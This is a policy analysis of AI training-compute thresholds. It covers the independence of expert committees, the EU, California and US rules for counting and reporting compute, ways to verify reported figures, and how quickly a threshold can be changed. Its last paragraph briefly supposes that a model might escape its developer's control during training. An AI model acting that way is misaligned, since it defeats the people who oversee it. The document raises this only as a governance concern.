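The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private health insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. The committee's votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children from poorer families.

In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and began replacing them, accusing the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. A study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, published that August, found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Conflict rules can therefore give a government a pretext for removing experts, especially if the rules are vague.

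The new committee weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge set aside the committee's votes and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The judge found that Kennedy had ignored the legal requirement for a balanced committee and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people.

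The government appealed only against the block on the appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address. By then the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The lawsuit had blocked the new members but had not brought back the old ones, so the committee had too few members to make recommendations on flu vaccines or anything else.

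Malone and Malone report in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* that the judges also asked whether a recommendation has any legal effect before the CDC adopts it. (Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees.) The answer could affect who can sue. If an AI committee only gave advice, outsiders might struggle to show that its unbalanced membership had harmed them.

### Why power makes appointments more valuable

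Suppose a minister wants to keep a threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the experts want 10^25. If their opinion is advisory, the minister can ignore it, and replacing them only avoids some embarrassment. Under a follow-or-explain duty, replacing them also saves the minister from justifying the decision. If the experts can set the threshold themselves, replacing them may be the only way to keep it at 10^26. Companies have a similar incentive to influence appointments, and they can offer sitting members well-paid jobs.

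The vaccine case fits this pattern because control of the committee brought influence over what insurers had to cover. But governments also remove experts with less power, such as Nutt, whose council could only advise. Malone and Malone report in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced the members of its clean air committee, whose advice it must follow or answer, under President Biden in 2021 and again under President Trump in 2025.

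Members of a body with binding powers can still be protected from dismissal. The Bank of England's rate-setters make binding decisions, but the Bank can remove them only with the Chancellor's consent and for reasons such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness. After *Braidwood* and *Slaughter*, it would be much harder to combine binding powers with this kind of protection in US federal law.

### Protections and their costs

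| Protection | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms without renewal | Replacing everyone at once, or rewarding compliant members | Knowledge goes out of date, and poor appointments last longer |
| Appointment from a shortlist by scientific academies | Choosing unqualified allies | Slower, and may favour established academics |
| Dismissal only for listed reasons, after a hearing | Removing members for unwelcome advice | Harder to remove members who do little work |
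| Automatic replacement from a ranked reserve list | Handpicking successors | The ranking may not match current needs |
| No change to the threshold without a quorum | Acting through a depleted committee | A government that likes the current threshold can leave seats empty |
| A written right to speak and publish | Silencing critics | Ministers may share less confidential information |
| Separate staff and budget | Controlling the committee's agenda | Expensive for a body that rarely meets |

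An advisory body like the EU panel mainly needs the protections that are easier to adopt. The Commission could drop the vague dismissal ground from its next call for applications. With the approval of the member states' committee, it could also amend the Implementing Regulation so that any dismissal requires a hearing and published reasons, and so that half the panel is replaced each year.

A committee that sets thresholds itself needs staggered terms and strict limits on dismissal as well. Congress could not impose such limits on dismissal for a federal board with binding power, but it could probably require the President to publish reasons for each dismissal. A quorum rule would slow a President who wanted to raise the threshold by appointing a new board, but a President who wanted to keep the threshold from being lowered could still dismiss the members and nominate no replacements.

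## What companies report about compute and who can check it

Even a well-chosen and well-protected committee needs figures on training compute, and almost all of them come from the companies that a threshold would regulate. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but a committee would have needed to know which operations the company had counted before comparing those models with other companies' models.

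### What a useful report contains

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask for only some of the information a committee would want when a company notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP:

| Item | Why a committee needs it | In an EU notification? |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | To compare the model with a threshold | Yes, to two significant figures |
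| Breakdown by training stage | To see what a different counting rule would change | Not listed |
| Numerical precision | To check the chip speed used in the estimate | Not listed |
| Method and assumptions | To judge how far off the total could be | Yes |
| Dates of training | To follow trends and match the report to other records | Not listed |
| Planned runs | To know how many models a threshold will soon cover | Only runs likely to exceed 10^25 |

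The most serious omission is the breakdown of the compute totals. A committee with only the totals could not tell which models would cross the threshold if the Commission changed its rule on synthetic data (training text that another model writes).

### What counts in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the AI Act when enforcing it. They do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In late August 2026, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines.

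As a general rule, companies should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. The difficult cases are these:

| Subject | Count | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Writing private data, including text the company discards | Writing data that is publicly accessible |
| Merged models | Training all the models that went into the merger | |
| Distillation | Any private training text the larger model writes | Training the larger model |
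| Reinforcement learning | Updating the model and, under the general rule, producing the answers it learns from | Training a separate model to score the answers |
| Research | | Failed experiments, safety tests |

The Commission's research centre ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and their work informed these guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025). As Erben and colleagues advised, the Commission excludes compute used for abandoned experiments. Against their advice, it counts compute used for generating private synthetic data and for training every model that goes into a merged model.

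The guidelines don't explain the rule on mergers, but it closes a loophole that Erben and colleagues had acknowledged in their proposal. The executive departed from expert advice on this point and arguably chose the safer rule.

### One training run, counted two ways

Companies can estimate compute from a model's design or from the chips they used. Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives

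6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU threshold.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips. The company used 10,000 of them for 900 hours, or 3.24 million seconds. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second and reached 37% of that speed (its utilisation), which gives

10,000 × (3.24 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.37 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the threshold.

The two results differ because the company's software saved memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recalculating them when needed. This added about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The guidelines exclude such recomputation, so the company should subtract a quarter of the hardware figure. Both methods then give 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

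Two further steps in training could each take the model over the threshold:

- *Synthetic data.* An earlier model of the same size wrote 6 trillion tokens, and the company kept a tenth of them. Writing costs about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in all, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If only the text the company kept counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24.
- *Reinforcement learning.* Suppose the company used no synthetic data but trained the model on a trillion tokens of its own answers. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) puts the cost at about two operations per parameter for producing each token and six for learning from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another pass through a reference model, which costs two more. At ten operations per parameter per token, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company counted only the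 six for learning, it would be 9.9 × 10^24.

Numerical precision can cause a larger error. Chips can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the EU counts both equally. A company that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit peak speed, with the same utilisation, will report about half the true figure.

#### A published calculation

Thomson Reuters, the information company, published a full hardware-based calculation for a model it built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second:

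| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on text | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 16 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 240 | 64 | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 256 | 137 | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Both reinforcement learning stages include 32 chips that ran models to grade the answers. The guidelines exclude training such models but do not mention running them, so another company might have left these chips out.

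The utilisation figures come from training a smaller model, and those for reinforcement learning varied widely. If the estimate for every stage were wrong in the same direction by the margins Chen and colleagues report, the total would change by about 17%, which is within the 30% error the Commission accepts.

An expert reviewer should question the 85% in the first row, because Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20% to 60%. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be much higher than the share of its peak speed it achieves. The guidelines specify only "GPU utilisation", so companies could enter either figure. If utilisation in the first stage were 40%, the total would fall by 29%, to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

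Chen and colleagues also left out the compute used to train Qwen originally. The guidelines count the compute used to train the weights (parameters) a company starts from, at least when the company checks whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Qwen uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as developers did with two of the models in the Commission's examples, the original training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The combined total would be 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the published figure but still below the threshold.

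### When a company must report

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can pass before training starts. The guidelines tell companies to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve chips in advance. If a company completes a plan on 1 March for a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training starts in May.

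A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because the Commission treats all the company's later training of a model as part of that model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold months later.

It is less clear how certain a company must be that its model will meet the threshold. The guidelines refer to a threshold that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet. Erben and colleagues proposed that a company give notice when it commits resources to the main training run, and wanted the Commission to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty.

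The 30% error margin raises a similar problem. If a company's estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. A company whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 does not have to notify, although the true figure could be 1.2 × 10^25.

#### Modified models

The Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on the stricter duties and must also notify the Commission. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

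Under the assumption about Qwen above, Thomson Reuters used about an eighth of the original compute and would not count as a new provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third. The rule also seems to apply to each modification separately. If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute used so far, the total would be more than double the original, but none of the companies would reach the one-third threshold.

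### Counting and reporting in the United States

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data or distillation and has no error margin. Developers don't have to report their compute, so the state may never see how a company worked out whether it had passed the threshold.

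The federal government planned to collect much more. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second with fast connections between machines. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in about a month.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter on large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months, and then answer the department's questions about safety tests and security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never adopted the rule.

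| | EU | SB 53 | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Unclear |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Computation during use | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Report to the government | Within two weeks | None on compute | Quarterly, under the proposed rule |

The quarterly reports would have suited a threshold committee better than the EU's notifications. A committee could have seen six months ahead how many models each possible threshold would cover, and compared one quarter with the next. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the committee would have learned little about finished models at first, though the reports on clusters would have been informative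 from the start.

### Capability that a count can miss

Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques that could give a model more capability than its training compute suggests. The Commission's guidelines, published later, deal with only some of them:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | All the developer's own fine-tuning counts |
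| Using a trained model to teach a new one | Up to ten times less training compute | The first model's training does not count |
| Enlarging a trained model and training it further | 20% to 76% less training compute | Earlier training counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times more computation during use | About 100 times less training compute | Not counted |

Pistillo and Villalobos would let regulators account for the saved compute by treating a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train with help from a larger model as if it had taken up to 5 × 10^25. This would catch some capable models that current thresholds miss, but it would replace a measured quantity with a guess about capability. They concede that their estimates rest on experiments designed for other purposes. It would be better for companies to report the actual count and say which of these techniques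 they used, so that experts could decide which models need testing.

Computation during use can't simply be added to the training total, because training compute is known when training ends, while a user can run a model for one second or all night, often on another company's computers. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A company could report the largest amount of computation per task it used in testing its model, so that a committee would know whether a reassuring result came from one quick attempt or a thousand long ones.

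### Who can check the figures

In April 2026 regulators had no independent technical way to check companies' figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found. The Commission's new enforcement powers help, but it still depends largely on records that the companies keep. Other evidence could help too:

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Number and type of chips, hours, power use | Misses companies' own data centres and runs split between providers |
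| Software that classifies computing work | Whether a cluster is training AI, with 95% accuracy in tests | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Electricity use | Rough scale of a run | Cannot tell AI training from, for example, climate simulation |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Operations performed | No working prototypes |

Electricity use is a useful rough check on reported compute. In the example above, 10,000 chips that each need 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling, would use about 10.8 million kilowatt-hours in 900 hours. A company that reported only 5,000 chips would have trouble explaining why it used twice as much electricity as those chips would need.

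But a bill doesn't show what the chips were used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a company with its own data centre that claims to use 20% of its computation for training and 80% for serving customers, when the whole site is training one model. The company would report only a fifth of the computation it used for training.

Counters on the chips could expose this. They would also have to log the data entering a cluster, because a company could otherwise present the results of an earlier training run as ordinary outside data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so a committee that has to advise on a threshold in 2027 can't wait for them.

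Employees may be a more practical source. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. An engineer who knows about an undisclosed run could reveal more than an electricity bill would, although a regulator can't count on anyone coming forward. The Office could also require providers to use both methods of estimation for any model near the threshold, and ask for an explanation if the results differ by more than 30%. This would make false reporting harder, because a provider would have to invent two consistent sets of records instead of one total.

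### Who may see them

Companies send notifications to the AI Office through a confidential online system called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets and public security. It must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, but does not have to publish their compute.

Companies have a real reason to keep a model's training compute secret. A competitor that knew the figure could compare it with the model's test scores and estimate how efficient the company's methods were. It might also infer what the next model would cost.

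The scientific panel doesn't automatically receive companies' notifications. Even if a third of its members back a request for a company's information, only three of them may see the reply. The others would have to judge the 10^25 threshold mostly from public estimates.

Publishing totals for groups of models would solve much of this. Every six months, the AI Office could publish the number of models in each compute range, merging any range with models from fewer than three companies into the next one. If there were 30 models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 between there and 10^26, and ten above that, anyone could see that a threshold of 10^26 would free 50 of the 60 from the presumption of systemic risk. Experts could also check forecasts such as Kumar and Manning's against the actual counts.

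These totals would be less useful for deciding whether to lower the threshold, because companies don't have to notify the Commission of models below 10^25 FLOP. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must usually document their compute and show it to the AI Office on request, but many open-source models are exempt. A short confidential report for every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP would supply most of the missing data. This would burden more companies, but those that already have to track their compute could report it with little extra work.

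### Which of these rules experts should write

Figures from different companies are comparable only if all the companies follow the same counting rules, which further strengthens the case for letting experts write binding ones. A company that disagrees with the guidelines can use its own reading of the Act and wait for the Commission to challenge it. The Commission can already set measurement methods for companies' documentation by delegated act. It could ask the scientific panel to draft these methods and promise to send a draft back with reasons before changing it, as it must with drafts from the EU's financial authorities.

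One objection is that binding rules go out of date when training methods change. The Commission thinks a complete list of what to count is not feasible. A standard could make binding the general rule that everything contributing to capability counts, and let the experts update the list of examples more often. Another objection is that companies will design around detailed rules. For example, a company might publish its synthetic data just before training on it, so that the exclusion for public synthetic data applies. But companies can design around vague rules too, and it is harder to prove that a company broke them.

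Experts can say that companies are able to estimate their compute to within 30%, or perhaps 15% after training ends. But it is a policy choice whether to treat a model estimated at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP as below the threshold. Cautious lawmakers could require notification from 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the lowest estimate at which a 30% error could mean the model is above the threshold.

Experts should not have the final say on access and publication. Those decisions require weighing commercial secrets and national security against the public's interest in knowing, and the panel would be ruling on its own access. But if the executive had the final say, it could keep the experts ignorant and then dismiss their advice as poorly informed. The legislature should therefore guarantee in law that the totals are published and that a few members without conflicts of interest have confidential access to individual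 figures. The executive could refuse the experts' requests for anything more only if it published its reasons.

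## How long it takes to change a threshold

A committee with good figures on training compute can still fail if its advice takes effect too late. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 experts recommend that the EU raise its compute threshold tenfold from 10^25 FLOP, or that California lower its threshold tenfold from 10^26. Depending on the procedure, the new threshold could apply after six months or after two years. In the EU, however, most of the delay so far has come before any procedure began.

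### Four calendars

Only some of the dates below are legal deadlines. The drafting times are assumptions, and a reluctant government could take much longer.

#### An EU delegated act

The European Commission's *Article 97* page gives the rules for changing the threshold in the AI Act. A fairly smooth change would go like this:

1. January to March 2027: the Commission drafts the act and consults experts from every member state.
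2. April: the public has four weeks to comment on the draft.
3. May: the Commission discusses the comments with the member states' experts, revises the draft and has it translated.
4. 1 June: the Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
5. 1 September: the three-month period for objections ends. Either institution can extend it by another three months, to 1 December.
6. About 1 October, or 1 January 2028 after an extension: the new threshold takes effect, following publication and the usual wait of 20 days.

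The public comment period comes from the Commission's own policy, set out in its *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), not from the AI Act. Steps 2 and 3 can be done in about six weeks. The Commission reports that it opened a recent draft on the EU's carbon market to comments on 8 December 2025, received replies from 33 organisations by 5 January, and discussed them with its expert group on 22 January.

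Parliament and the Council can shorten step 5 by both telling the Commission that they will not object. Neither can amend the act, so if either objects, the act fails and the Commission has to start again with a new draft. Some EU laws also let the Commission adopt an urgent delegated act that applies immediately unless one of the two institutions objects, but Article 97 does not.

#### An EU implementing act

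The Commission could use an implementing act only if legislators first removed the threshold number from the AI Act. Drafting and public comments would take as long as before. The committee of member states could then vote on 1 June, and if it approved the draft, the new threshold could apply from about 1 July.

If the committee were deadlocked and the measure concerned health or safety, the Commission would have until 1 July to go to the appeal committee, which would have to give its opinion by 1 September. The threshold would then take effect around 1 October, no sooner than under an undisputed delegated act.

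The calendar above may be optimistic. The Commission published its draft rules for the scientific panel in October 2024 and adopted them in March 2025, about five months after public comments opened. The same steps take a little over two months in the calendar.

#### A California bill

The Department of Technology's first report under SB 53 is due on 1 January 2027. A legislator then has until about late February to introduce a bill to change the threshold. The bill must normally pass its first house by early June and the second by mid-September, and the governor has until about mid-October to sign it. Ordinary laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from 1 January 2028.

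Legislators can make an urgent bill effective as soon as the governor signs it, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house. If an ordinary bill stalls in 2027, they can take it up again in 2028, and the change then takes effect in January 2029.

#### A board that sets the threshold itself

Suppose California had a board with the power to set the threshold by regulation, under the state's ordinary rule-making law. The board publishes a draft on 1 February, takes comments for 45 days and votes on 15 April. The Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days, until about 27 May, to check whether the regulation is lawful.

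Regulations filed by 31 May normally take effect on 1 July, and those filed between June and August on 1 October. Filing a week late could therefore delay a regulation by three months, unless the board showed good cause for an earlier date. The Bank of England's committee can change interest rates within about a day of voting because the law does not require it to consult the public first, not simply because experts make the decision.

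### How far the numbers drift

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, then over m months it grows by

drift = g^(m/12)

With fivefold growth, a delay of 18 months gives 5^1.5, or about 11. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and the table uses the higher rate:

| Procedure | In force if all goes well | Drift | In force after a dispute or missed deadline | Drift |
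|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU implementing act | July 2027 | 2.2 times | October 2027 | 3.3 times |
| State board | July 2027 | 2.2 times | October 2027 | 3.3 times |
| EU delegated act | October 2027 | 3.3 times | January 2028 | 5 times |
| California bill | January 2028 | 5 times | January 2029 | 25 times |

If compute grows fourfold a year, it would increase 2 times during the 6-month delay, 2.8 times during the 9-month delay, 4 times during the 12-month delay and 16 times during the 24-month delay. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that even these figures may now be too high for some companies.

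A committee that wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest models should therefore set it for the middle of the period when it will apply. If a new threshold takes effect in nine months and the next one follows a year later, that midpoint is 15 months away. At fourfold annual growth, the committee should recommend a figure about 5.7 times the one it would choose from today's data.

But this growth rate measures how much compute developers use and does not directly measure danger. A second rate measures how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only the initial training on text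 and excludes improvements from later training.

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. After three years of fourfold annual growth in the training compute of the largest models, a threshold that kept pace with them would be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that kept covering the same level of performance would have fallen to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, because reaching that level takes less compute over time. A faster procedure for changing the threshold is little use to a government that has not decided which kind of threshold it wants.

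### Why the EU's threshold has not moved

The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since 1 August 2024. It was discussing a change in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that many models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach the frontier with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it. The spokesperson said only that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add capability tests.

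The European Commission was also waiting for evidence. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from around March 2025, mentioned the possibility of a new figure and additional thresholds, and said that the Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify models.

By July a change had considerable support, from France and Germany as well as from experts such as Bengio. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital laws. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Joint Research Centre published six studies in October, including the one on compute thresholds.

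The Commission now had the legal power to act, a study recommending 10^26 and two large governments that wanted a higher figure, but it still did not commit to an update. Its internal note of February 2026 put the rules for enforcement first. The note also included the threshold review among the year's priorities but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk, LexisNexis reported. In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and still found no commitment to an update.

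The latest public information gives no sign of a decision. The AI Board met on 18 November 2026, and Uuk's summary mentions AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes and the Board's own rules, but not the threshold. The European Commission did not list the threshold among the subjects of the scientific panel's November meeting either. The Board's next meeting should take place in early March.

#### Was the procedure to blame?

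The length of the procedure explains very little of the delay. By early December 2026 the Commission had held the power to change the threshold for 28 months, long enough for three delegated acts in a row at nine months each. If it had begun drafting when the studies came out in October 2025, a new threshold could have applied in July 2026, just before it gained the power to fine companies.

An amendment to the AI Act itself moved faster, even though Parliament and the Council had to agree on a text, which is harder than not objecting to one. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the two institutions adopted it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a little over eight months after the proposal.

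The main difference was probably a deadline. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems that would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, so everyone involved knew the consequence of being late. It took effect six days before that date. The compute threshold had no comparable deadline, and LexisNexis notes that the Commission may decide when to act if a law doesn't specify timing.

Disagreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold probably mattered too. Pinsent Masons pointed out that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while lowering it would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved. Lowering it was also less urgent because the Commission could designate a capable model individually, whatever its training compute. Staffing may have played a part. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) called the Commission under-resourced in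 February 2025, and a year later the Commission still had to write the rules for enforcement.

French and German pressure is a less convincing explanation for the delay, because both governments wanted a change. Their pressure may have made a higher threshold look like a favour to their companies, but there is no direct evidence that this delayed the Commission.

### US limits on computer exports

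The United States had a similar problem with export controls in the 1990s, and its procedure did cause delay. The government wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is a different quantity from the total computation of a training run. In 1994 it raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

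From 1996, the United States required a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. For military buyers the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS. Then it emerged that an American company had supplied computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The President could raise this level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

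Apple turned the result into an advertisement. In 1999 its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and the company promoted it as a supercomputer. The government then raised the notification level five times:

| New level (MTOPS) | Announced | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 |
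| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 |

The level rose 95-fold in a little over two years. Under the 180-day rule, each new figure was nearly obsolete by the time it took effect. President Clinton announced the increase to 28,000 in the same month that 12,500 took effect, and the 28,000 level lasted less than a month. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in late 2000, which explains the shorter waits in the last two rows.

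The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was not satisfied by shorter waits. It had criticised the 1996 limits for relying on a Stanford study that gave little evidence for its claim that such computers had become impossible to control, and did not examine what hostile countries could do with them. In 2002 it found that the President's case for 190,000 MTOPS had not properly assessed the military uses of such computers or the effect on national security. The increases followed what companies could sell, and nobody had shown that the computers released from control were harmless.

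The auditors' most serious criticism, reported in December 2000, was that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to decide which computers to control. They also reported that buyers could link many uncontrolled machines to get the performance of a controlled one. The government had needed two months to change the MTOPS threshold, but it replaced MTOPS itself only in 2006, more than five years after the report, once the countries that coordinate such controls had agreed on a new measure.

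A compute threshold for AI could also stop working if algorithms or computation during use become the main source of new abilities. A committee that can only change the number may keep adjusting it anyway, so its mandate should include saying when to replace the measure.

### Five ways to prevent long delays

#### Fixed dates for a decision

A law can require the executive to decide by a certain date whether to change the threshold. The European Commission says the AI Act already requires it to review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, but the Act sets no interval for reviewing the compute threshold. A yearly deadline would address the main weakness in the EU's history, which was that nobody was obliged to start the process. It would also make it easier to sue over inaction.

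The executive could still meet the date by deciding to change nothing, so the law should require a reasoned decision, not just a review. Review dates can also be too close together. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, but a delegated act takes about nine months. The second review would start before the first change applied, as happened with the American computer limits. Short intervals therefore require a faster procedure, or reviewers who take pending changes into account.

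#### Automatic indexing

A formula can change the threshold without a new decision. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 and multiplies it by four every year, so that it reaches 6.4 × 10^26 by January 2030. If the largest model in 2027 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the compute used for the largest model then only doubles each year, it will reach 4 × 10^27 in 2030. The largest model would go from 50 times the threshold to about six times, and the law would cover a much narrower group of models than legislators intended.

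A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which Kumar and Manning considered, would avoid this. But one company could raise the threshold for all the others. If it trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor's new model at 2 × 10^26 would escape the extra duties.

Governments index tax brackets to inflation without much trouble because they want to keep the brackets' real value constant, and inflation measures how that value changes. No index measures the danger of AI models nearly as well. Indexing is best for a threshold meant to keep the number of covered models manageable, and the experts should be able to suspend the indexing.

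#### Expiry dates

If a threshold expires after two years, legislators or officials must act to keep it. The expiry of glyphosate's approval forced the Commission to decide in 2023 even though member states were deadlocked.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if nobody renews the threshold. If the extra duties end when it expires, companies that dislike them only need to prevent a renewal. If the duties instead extend to every model, small developers could face rules that weren't designed for them. A safer default is a figure already written into the law, such as the lower end of a statutory range.

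Governments can also get around an expiry date. The law behind US export controls lapsed in 1994, and presidents kept the controls in force for years by declaring a national emergency. Some powers renew by default. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold lasts five years from August 2024, but it is extended unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end (European Commission).

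#### Temporary changes with later confirmation

An executive or board could change the threshold immediately and consult afterwards. California already allows this for ordinary regulations. An agency that shows there is an emergency can adopt a rule after a review of about ten days. The rule normally expires after 180 days unless the agency completes the full procedure or readopts it. If testers found in January that models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could carry out serious cyberattacks, a board could lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before the end of the month.

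Temporary rules can last much longer than planned. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to ban all chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The ban may have been the right policy, but it remained temporary for seven years. A law on AI could limit temporary changes to one renewal and require the expert committee to publish its evidence before that renewal.

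The executive might also call ordinary developments an emergency to avoid public comments. Requiring the experts to agree that there is an urgent danger would make this harder. Their approval is particularly useful in an emergency because no one else has time to examine the evidence.

#### Different speeds for tightening and loosening

If failing to cover a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one, it makes sense to lower a threshold quickly and raise it slowly. For example, the board could be allowed to lower it within 30 days but required to hold a full consultation and give six months' notice before raising it. The American computer limits worked partly like this, because the notice to Congress delayed only increases.

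The threshold could gradually become too low. Suppose a board halves it in response to each of three alarming discoveries, from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and two of the discoveries turn out to be wrong. Each correction takes a year, and companies run unnecessary tests in the meantime. Inspectors with three times as many models to examine may also overlook the dangerous ones. Quick reductions should therefore be temporary unless the board confirms them.

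A sudden reduction could also take effect partway through a developer's two- or three-month training run. The developer could then have to give the state a safety plan for a model it had designed to stay below the old threshold. The law could let the run continue but require the plan and the tests before release. If the danger arises during training, for example because the model might escape its developer's control, the board would need the power to apply the duties at once.
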